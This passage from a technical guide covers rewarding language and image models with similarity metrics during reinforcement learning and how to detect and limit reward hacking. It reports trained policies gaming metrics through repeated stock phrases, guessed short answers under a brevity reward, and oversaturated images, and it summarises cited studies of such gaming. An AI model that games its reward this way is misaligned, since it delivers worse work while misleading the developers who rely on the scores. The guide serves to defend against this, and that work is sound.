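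Handmade edits can also miss errors typical of a particular kind of text. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* found that 29% of a set of Chinese–English social media translations scored above 0.7 on XCOMET even though people rated them 0 or 1 out of 3. The set contains equal numbers of translations at each rating from 0 to 3, so XCOMET gave a high score to about 59% of the poor translations. Its average score was 0.568 for translations without errors and 0.743 for those with severe errors.

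One of these translations, "Teacher, how many meters of this did you buy?", scored 0.880. The writer was asking about the price, because the Chinese word for "meter" is internet slang for money. The researchers believe XCOMET rewards staying close to the words of the source, as literal translations like this one do. They describe XCOMET as a quality-estimation metric, so they probably ran it without references, and a good reference might have exposed some of the errors. Any designer can make the same count with a few hundred rated outputs from the intended domain.

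### Human references against one another

If each prompt has several references, the designer can treat one of them as the output and score it against the rest. With C references R₁, …, R_C and a metric M, the leave-one-out score is

L = (1/C) · Σᵢ M(Rᵢ, all references except Rᵢ)

The policy's outputs should also be scored against C − 1 references at a time, because extra references raise some metrics. L then shows what a competent person would score. If the policy already scores higher than L, a further rise in reward can't mean its outputs are becoming more like an individual person's. The outputs may be moving towards the consensus instead.

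Systems had passed this point by 2020. The table shows the BLEU scores that Caglayan and colleagues found.

| Task | Human writers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| English captions for photographs | 19.5 | 30.3 |
| English captions for videos | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| Chinese captions for videos | 17.3 | 25.3 |

The human writers scored slightly higher than the systems on METEOR and CIDEr for translation and English video captions, but lower on the other two tasks. Caglayan and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot support claims that a system writes as well as people.

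A translation system that outscores the human reference today may really be better. Kim and colleagues examined the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where experts mark errors in both human and machine translations. The human reference ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 and for none of three in 2024. Experts marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference passages, depending on the language pair. If a policy scores above L, people should therefore compare its translations directly with the references, seeing the source but not knowing which text is the reference.

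Errors in references do more harm when the metric makes little use of the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) measured this in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, using 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions. They kept each translation and replaced either its source or its reference with one from another example.

| Metric | Unchanged | Source replaced | Reference replaced |
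|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 |
| XCOMET | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

Replacing the reference damaged COMET's score 10.4 times as much as replacing the source. The ratio was 1.5 for XCOMET and 1.3 for MetricX, though for translations out of English the two replacements affected MetricX roughly equally. Gain and colleagues argue that the source should be the main standard, because a translation has to preserve the source's meaning.

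A designer who rewards a policy with COMET can't count on the source to correct a bad reference. Isolated mistakes in references mostly add noise to the reward, since the policy doesn't see the reference and can't predict the mistakes. But the policy can learn a habit that many references share, such as leaving out a polite phrase, so the designer should check the references for repeated errors.

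### Best of n as a rehearsal

The tests so far can only reveal flaws that the designer thinks to look for. Best-of-n sampling can reveal others because the model supplies the candidates. The model writes n outputs for each prompt, the metric picks the one with the highest score, and people compare it with an ordinary sample without knowing which is which. The designer then repeats this with larger values of n.

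If people prefer the highest-scoring of n outputs more often as n grows, the metric is a useful guide at least up to the largest n tested. If their preference stays level, the extra score doesn't reflect quality. If it falls, choosing by score has begun to favor outputs that the metric overrates.

The usual measure of how far this selection moves from the starting model is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much likelier the selected outputs have become:

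KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than a given output. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is the factor by which selection multiplies the output's probability. The average logarithm of this factor is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

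| n | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 2,048 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL in nats | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 10.0 |

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, which is close to the true value when the model rarely writes the same output twice. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. For short translations, where samples often repeat, selection may therefore shift the model's output distribution less than the table suggests.

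Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner outscores a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 98.5% for n = 64. If the winner scores higher on the metric in 98% of comparisons but people prefer it in only 55%, most of the selection has been for features that people don't value.

This test can also reveal rare tricks. If one output in a thousand exploits a flaw and outscores all the others, such an output will be the top-scoring one for about 6% of prompts at n = 64. With 500 prompts, people would have about 31 examples in which to notice the trick.

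*Learning to summarize from human feedback* used this method to compare ROUGE with learned reward models, choosing from up to 2,048 summaries per post. Quality peaked earlier with ROUGE, and at a substantially lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched human preferences on about 57% of pairs from a conventionally trained model, but did no better than chance, at about 50%, on pairs from a model trained on human feedback.

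Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a formula for the typical curve. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and selected outputs with smaller ones trained to imitate it. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in quality was close to

d · (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Suppose people's average rating rises by 0.30 at n = 4 and by 0.40 at n = 16. Solving for α and β puts the peak at a d of about 1.7, or n ≈ 47, so going far beyond that should make the outputs worse. Two noisy measurements give only a rough estimate, and Gao's group did not test similarity metrics, but the calculation suggests which values of n to try next.

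### What the tests miss

Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely as it was, but training has no such limit. Suppose a trick appears once in a million outputs. Taking the best of 64 for 500 prompts requires 32,000 samples, which have about a 3% chance of including the trick. A training run with a million samples has at least a 63% chance of producing it if training doesn't make it rarer, and each success makes the next one more likely.

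Gao and colleagues write that best-of-n "searches very locally", whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced. With 60,000 samples per prompt, best-of-n reaches a KL divergence of only 10 nats from the starting model. One of the over-optimised policies in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had a KL divergence of 250, which no feasible number of samples could match.

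KL divergence is therefore a poor way to translate a best-of-n result into a limit for training, and the metric's own score works better. Both studies found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning give outputs of similar quality at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model. The designer should record the highest average score at which people still judged the best-of-n outputs to be good. Once training exceeds that score, the test no longer provides evidence about quality.

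Studies of preference reward models and language-model judges show that a reward can pass such tests and still fail in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly under best-of-n, but the policies trained on two of them quickly got worse because they gamed the reward. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that some reward models did well on its benchmark and under best-of-n but lagged in training. These models were built from a different base model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts. The designer should at least run the tests with the actual starting policy and training prompts.

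*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared an off-the-shelf language model used as a judge with a version trained to judge better. When both judges reasoned before answering, the policy trained on the improved judge peaked at a quality rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that the policy trained on the off-the-shelf judge had at the same training step. The improved judge would therefore have looked better in a test at the peak but worse in a test at the end.

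For trained metrics, the amount of rating data also limits how far a policy can usefully move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied reward models trained on M pairwise comparisons and policies allowed to move K nats from the starting model. The achievable gain in quality grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no gain and may do harm. Each extra nat of useful movement therefore requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. The theory also multiplies M by the share of the data relevant to a given prompt, so a metric with few ratings for a domain supports much less movement there. Aouad and colleagues tested this with best-of-n sampling and a related way of reweighting outputs, but did not train policies with reinforcement learning.

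A more demanding test is to train a small policy on the metric with no KL penalty, as Deriu's group did with dialogue metrics. The designer uses this policy only to find bad outputs that score high, and can add each one to the list of outputs that should fail. This training can still fail to expose the metric's worst flaw, as it did in those experiments.

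## Watching a training run and limiting gaming

Tests done before training can't show that a metric will resist gaming for the whole run, so the developer also has to watch the run. The reward curve is of little help because it rises whether the model is gaming the metric or really improving.

### What to log

In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to rewrite English text so that translation systems would translate it badly. In the most successful version, the main reward was the drop in COMETKiwi's score for the resulting Italian translations. Smaller rewards covered the rewrite's length, its cosine similarity to the original and its grammar.

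After 2,000 steps, the most frequent word pair in the rewrites was "go to", which occurred 30 times, compared with 29 in the original texts. By step 3,500, "high high" occurred 1,965 times and "high stake" 242 times. The rewards for grammar and similarity had not prevented this repetition. Counting word pairs takes a few lines of code and reveals it immediately. Zogaj and colleagues used these counts, together with grammar and naturalness scores, to choose which version of the model to keep. The chosen version lowered the average COMETKiwi score from 0.63 to 0.48.

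Another of their runs shows the value of a held-out metric. They trained a model on Sentinel, a network that estimates how hard a text will be to translate from the English alone. The Sentinel score fell from −1.56 to −2.01, which indicates harder text, but the translations' score on COMETKiwi, the held-out metric, rose slightly from 0.63 to 0.66. The model had learned to write text that Sentinel scored as harder but that was no harder to translate.

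A held-out metric should use a different base network from the reward and measure a different quality. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev using the preference model HPSv2 as the reward. The colors became oversaturated, yet the model's scores rose on three held-out metrics that, much like HPSv2, estimate how appealing an image is. Its score on a benchmark that checks whether images contain what the prompt asks for fell from 61.3 to 58.8.

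A useful log contains at least:

- two held-out metrics, chosen as above
- the average output length and the share of outputs that reach the length limit
- the share of repeated word runs within each output
- the share of prompts that receive the same output, ignoring capitals and punctuation
- the most frequent word pairs, next to those in the references
- the standard deviation of the rewards within each group
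- the KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence should be measured on the current policy's samples, because the starting model's samples will almost never contain a strange text that the policy has begun to write. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues compared short runs that rewarded correct answers with runs that rewarded an easily gamed property, such as brevity. Measured on the trained policy's samples, the gamed runs had moved 2.8 to 23 times as far from the starting model on mathematics as the runs that rewarded correct answers. But when measured on the starting model's samples, one gamed run appeared to have moved less than the run that rewarded correct answers (0.15 against 0.68).

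People also need to read outputs at regular intervals. A random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including an output with a fault that affects one in 20, but only a 39% chance if the fault affects one in 100. Reading the highest-scoring outputs as well improves the odds, because outputs that successfully game the metric will be among them.

### How GRPO magnifies tiny differences

Rewards of 0.800, 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803 have a standard deviation of only 0.0011. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by this standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as for rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. When a policy's samples become alike, training can therefore give large weight to differences that are mostly noise in the metric.

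The small constant that Garcia-Estrada and colleagues add to the denominator reduces the problem. With a constant of 0.01, the best of the four nearly equal outputs gets an advantage of +0.13 instead of +1.34, while advantages in a group with a standard deviation of 0.24 shrink by only 4%. The constant should be about as large as the metric's noise.

Wang and colleagues blame this magnification for gaming in image generation. When they trained on HPSv2, image quality collapsed around step 160 while the score kept rising. When they trained on UnifiedReward, another scoring model, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were closer together within each group, which fits their explanation, but the two scoring models also differ in other ways.

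To remedy this, they have a vision-language model compare every pair of images in a group. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of the other images it beats. They also tried a less compute-intensive version that calculates win rates from UnifiedReward's ordinary scores.

| Reward | Prompt benchmark |
|---|---|
| None | 61.3 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.6 |
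| UnifiedReward, win rates from scores | 64.3 |
| Direct pairwise comparison | 69.5 |

The version that takes less compute substantially reduced the dark drift, so switching from scores to win rates must account for some of the benefit. Win rates limit outliers. In a group of eight without ties, the best output gets an advantage of +1.53, whereas with raw scores, a single output far above seven equal ones would get +2.65. GRPO still magnifies small gaps, so the benefit can't come from fixing that problem. The four nearly equal outputs above have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give the same advantages as before. To ignore tiny gaps as well, a designer can count scores that differ by less than a set margin as ties.

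Direct comparison brought most of the gain on the benchmark, but it also used a different judge. It stayed effective when the researchers reversed 10% of the judgments at random, scoring 67.9. With eight images per group, computing rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3, and with 16 images it took 22 seconds instead of 5. A similarity metric that takes little compute can supply win rates with almost no extra computation.

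### When a KL penalty fails

Whether a KL penalty prevents gaming depends on how rare the metric's large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that loosening the penalty can lead to arbitrarily high quality if errors are light-tailed, meaning that their probability falls at least exponentially with their size. If the probability falls more slowly, the errors are heavy-tailed, and some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model.

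Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t². Then one output in a trillion has an error above one million. If the policy moves 0.1% of its probability to those outputs, its average reward rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. The quality of the other 99.9% of its outputs doesn't change. If the probability of an error larger than t were e⁻ᵗ instead, outputs that rare would have errors of about 28, and the same shift would add only 0.03 to the average reward.

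Kwa and colleagues searched several reward models for extreme scores and found results consistent with light tails. BLEU, F1 and cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so they can't produce the extreme case, but they can still be gamed if the KL penalty is weak. Suppose one output in a million scores 0.8 above all others. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty predicts that this output will make up 99.8% of all outputs when β is 0.04, but only 0.3% when β is 0.1.

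GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation but does not scale the penalty, so the penalty's effective weight is smaller than β. With a standard deviation of 0.24, a β of 0.04 acts like 0.01 on the original reward scale. With the nearly equal rewards above, it acts like 0.00004. The penalty therefore weakens as the samples become more alike.

### A penalty with a guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* proves that penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead can guarantee an improvement in quality. This divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the starting model's outputs, where w is the factor by which the policy has changed an output's probability. The 0.02-nat shift in the heavy-tailed example has a chi-squared divergence of about one million, so this penalty would rule it out.

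For a policy that produces one output per prompt, the reasoning is short. Rescale the reward and the true quality so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting model, and let ρ be their correlation, assumed positive. Then

reward = ρ · quality + √(1 − ρ²) · error

where the error also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with chi-squared divergence D can raise the average error by at most √D. If the average reward has risen by g, quality must therefore have risen by at least

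(g − √((1 − ρ²) · D)) / ρ

If the correlation is 0.6, the reward gain is 0.45 and D is 0.25, quality has risen by at least 0.08 standard deviations. If D is 1 for the same reward gain, the formula no longer guarantees that quality has risen at all. A good correlation on the starting model's outputs therefore supports only a limited amount of training.

For agents, the paper applies the penalty to the states and actions that the policy visits instead of to its action probabilities, because a small change at every step, such as steering slightly to the left, can lead an agent to places it never visited before. Penalizing visited states and actions led to better true performance in all the environments tested, and the chi-squared version was less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than the KL version. The method requires training an extra network to estimate how far the visited states have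 shifted.

### What the penalty costs, and applying it selectively

A penalty limits the loss of diversity but also holds back real improvement. *AR-GRPO* reports that, for a small image generator, a standard quality measure rose from 194 to 221 without a KL penalty and to 212 with one. Diversity, measured as the share of real images that the generated ones cover, fell from 0.46 to 0.32 without the penalty and to 0.40 with it.

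*GARDO* (2025) tries to reduce this drawback by penalizing only images whose reward is uncertain. It estimates the uncertainty with several reward models, though the policy trains on just one of them. It also replaces the KL penalty's reference model during training, so that an outdated model doesn't limit the policy's improvement. These two changes reduced gaming while keeping training as fast as it was without a penalty. Adding a term that favors varied images raised a diversity score from 19.98 to 24.95.

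The method needs extra reward models whose errors differ. If they all overrate the same kind of image, their scores will match and the penalty won't apply. Replacing the reference model removes any fixed limit on how far the policy can move over a long run, so the developer should keep measuring the policy's distance from the original model.

### Stopping early

Early stopping works because a trick that is rare at first takes time to spread. *AR-GRPO* reports that the reward rose throughout training while performance got worse later. It evaluates the model from step 100 for images of a given class and from step 300 for images from a text prompt.

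The right time to stop training differs between models. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained four language models with PPO on a preference reward model. Gaming began after about 10,000 steps in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and after about 1,500 in a 9-billion-parameter one. A Qwen model showed no clear collapse. The developer therefore has to save versions often and compare them on held-out metrics. Early stopping also gives up whatever the model could still have learned from a better reward.

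### Mixing in likelihood training

Continuing to train on human-written references counteracts a collapse because it keeps the policy's probability for those texts from falling too low. This rescued the BLEURT-trained translation models and made summaries from ROUGE-trained models more readable. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes a related method for image generators, DDRL, which ties the policy to a fixed set of real data.

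Mixed training penalises forgetting far more than an occasional bad output. If the policy moves 1% of its probability from all its usual outputs to a nonsense text, each reference becomes 1% less likely, and the loss rises by only 0.01 nats. If the policy outputs a hotel review instead of normal translations, the loss becomes very large. Mixed training is therefore a good first response to a general collapse, but it does little to stop a stock phrase that appears now and then.

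It also pulls the policy towards the style and errors of the references, and can damage abilities they don't cover. In the *RIVAL* experiments by Li and colleagues, supervised training on Chinese–English translation lowered a model's English–German BLEU from 27.23 to 22.16. After reinforcement learning with their method, the score was 25.25. A mixture may do less damage than supervised training alone.

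### Coarse, capped and reshaped rewards

A coarse reward groups scores into a few levels, so the policy gains nothing from small improvements within a level. *AR-GRPO* uses three levels but provides little evidence that this limits gaming, because its reward also includes the original scores and the paper doesn't test the levels without them.

Zogaj and colleagues offer a little more evidence. They first gave rewrites more reward the closer their embeddings were to the original, but the model then made only minimal edits, and training collapsed earlier. They switched to +0.5 for a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 and −0.5 below it, which rewards preserving the meaning but gives no extra reward for copying. Under GRPO, coarse levels like these provide no signal when every sample in a group reaches the same level. They also magnify small differences at a boundary. If one of eight samples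 scores 0.701 and the rest score 0.699, that sample gets the maximum advantage of +2.65.

Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, PAR, computes

1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀)))

where r is the output's score and r₀ is the score of a response from the starting model. Raising r from r₀ to r₀ + 3 adds 0.45 to the reward, but raising it by another 3 adds only 0.045. Unlike potential-based shaping, PAR deliberately reduces the incentive to seek extreme scores.

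They compared it with other methods on a small Gemma model. The table shows how often a language model picked the trained model's answers over the starting model's, after correcting for length.

| Training | Preferred | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unchanged reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
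| Rescaled between lowest and highest score so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping failed here, probably because the clipping range follows the average and so moves up as the policy finds higher-scoring outputs. A fixed ceiling on the reward did help in a separate experiment. PAR mainly lengthened the period in which both reward and quality stayed high, so the exact stopping point matters less. It improved the best version from each run much less. The reward also levels off during that period, which can serve as a signal to stop.

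PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO. Fu and colleagues suspect that PAR mainly stabilises PPO's second network, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's rescaling probably also weakens the effect, since it stretches the small gaps at the top of the curve again.

Most similarity scores already lie between 0 and 1, so bounding them again gains little. It is more useful to cap the reward at a fixed score below 1, which could be the highest score at which people still approved of best-of-n outputs. Once every sample for a prompt exceeds the cap, all the rewards are equal and GRPO stops training on that prompt. The cap also removes the reward for improvements above it that the metric could have measured correctly.

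### Retraining the reward against the policy

Before each round of policy training, *RIVAL* retrains its reward model to score strong translations above the policy's latest ones. The retraining also includes some of the policy's older translations, so that earlier ways of gaming the reward don't start working again.

GPT-4o rated the accuracy of video subtitles at 2.52 before training, 2.69 after the first round, 3.28 after the second and 3.06 after the third. Supervised training reached 2.97. Li and colleagues attribute the decline in the third round to the freedom a purely comparative reward gives the policy. On a second dataset, they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU, and both BLEU and COMETKiwi rose in every round. Without that addition, BLEU for English-to-Chinese translation fell from 33.34 to 30.14 over the three rounds.

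GPT-4o also wrote the strong translations for the subtitles, and its own work was rated 3.99, so the ratings may partly reflect similarity to GPT-4o. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each round requires new translations and more training for a reward model with 72 billion parameters, ten times the size of the policy. Formulas such as BLEU can't be retrained this way, though a designer can add a trained penalty for outputs that game them.

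### Combining metrics, and how policies game the combination

Adding a second metric to the reward helps only with faults that the metric penalises. CIDEr stopped SPICE-trained captions from rambling, a grammar term removed stray words from CLIP-trained captions, and ArtifactReward made generated images more realistic. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, adding CLIP similarity to HPSv2 restored the benchmark score, but the images were still somewhat oversaturated.

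Combining two rewards can also create a problem that neither causes alone. *Multi-Reward Hacking*, from October 2026, studies a hard main reward combined with an easy secondary one. Suppose a serious attempt at a math problem succeeds 30% of the time and is always long, while a short guess is always wrong. If correctness and brevity each earn 1 point, the attempt earns 0.3 on average and the guess earns 1. For a simplified model of this setup with two yes-or-no rewards, Li and colleagues prove that GRPO converges to the easy behavior, whatever the policy did at first. The result holds for any rule for combining the rewards that treats them equally and gives credit for either one alone.

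Qwen3 models were trained to solve mathematics problems, with a second reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | Solved, 1.7B | Tokens | Solved, 4B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 479 | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
| Average of both | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
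| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Both, standardised separately | 15.1% | 9 | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 |

When the reward was the average of correctness and brevity, the models stopped reasoning and wrote only a guessed answer. Reducing brevity's weight to 10% didn't prevent this because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. On a hard problem where no sample is correct, each sample's reward is either 0 or 0.1, and GRPO treats these exactly like 0 and 1. In another experiment, a reward for any negative answer replaced the brevity reward. A weight of 10% was safe for the larger model, but the smaller one eventually gave almost only negative answers at every weight tried.

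The last row shows their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating. A wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer scores 0.5 and a correct short one scores 1. The method lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points and shortened the answers by 33% to 44%. The critique reward that gave a bonus only for correct choices follows the same principle. If the developer doesn't know which reward to put first, the method trains a copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and picks the reward that changes the model least. This adds training runs, and a small change doesn't prove that a reward is sound.

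The sum of BLEU and COMETKiwi worked well for translation, probably because it is hard to score well on either without translating. The risk of gaming is greater when a designer adds a reward for length, format or grammar, since a fluent stock sentence can earn it every time. The designer can limit this by rewarding these properties only when similarity exceeds a threshold that worthless outputs don't reach.

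### From warning sign to first remedy

| Sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while a held-out metric falls | The policy exploits errors in the reward | Return to the last good version, then add a metric that penalises the new outputs |
| Many prompts get the same output | One text scores well against most references | Mix in likelihood training or add a second metric |
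| A word pair is far more common than in the references | A stock phrase raises the score in many contexts | Stop earlier and penalise the phrase's overuse |
| Outputs reach the length limit | Padding or repetition earns credit | Merge duplicates and give precision more weight |
| Outputs shrink to a few words | An easy secondary reward dominates, or matching is too strict | Pay the secondary reward only after success, or loosen the matching rule |
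| Rewards within groups are nearly equal but the policy keeps moving | GRPO magnifies noise | Add a constant to the denominator or count small gaps as ties |
| Samples for each prompt become alike | The policy settles on a consensus output | Strengthen the KL penalty or reward variety |
| A trained reward misjudges recent outputs | The policy has left the range of the rating data | Retrain the reward on recent outputs |
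| All metrics rise but readers object | The held-out metrics share the reward's flaw | Stop, collect human ratings and replace the held-out metrics |
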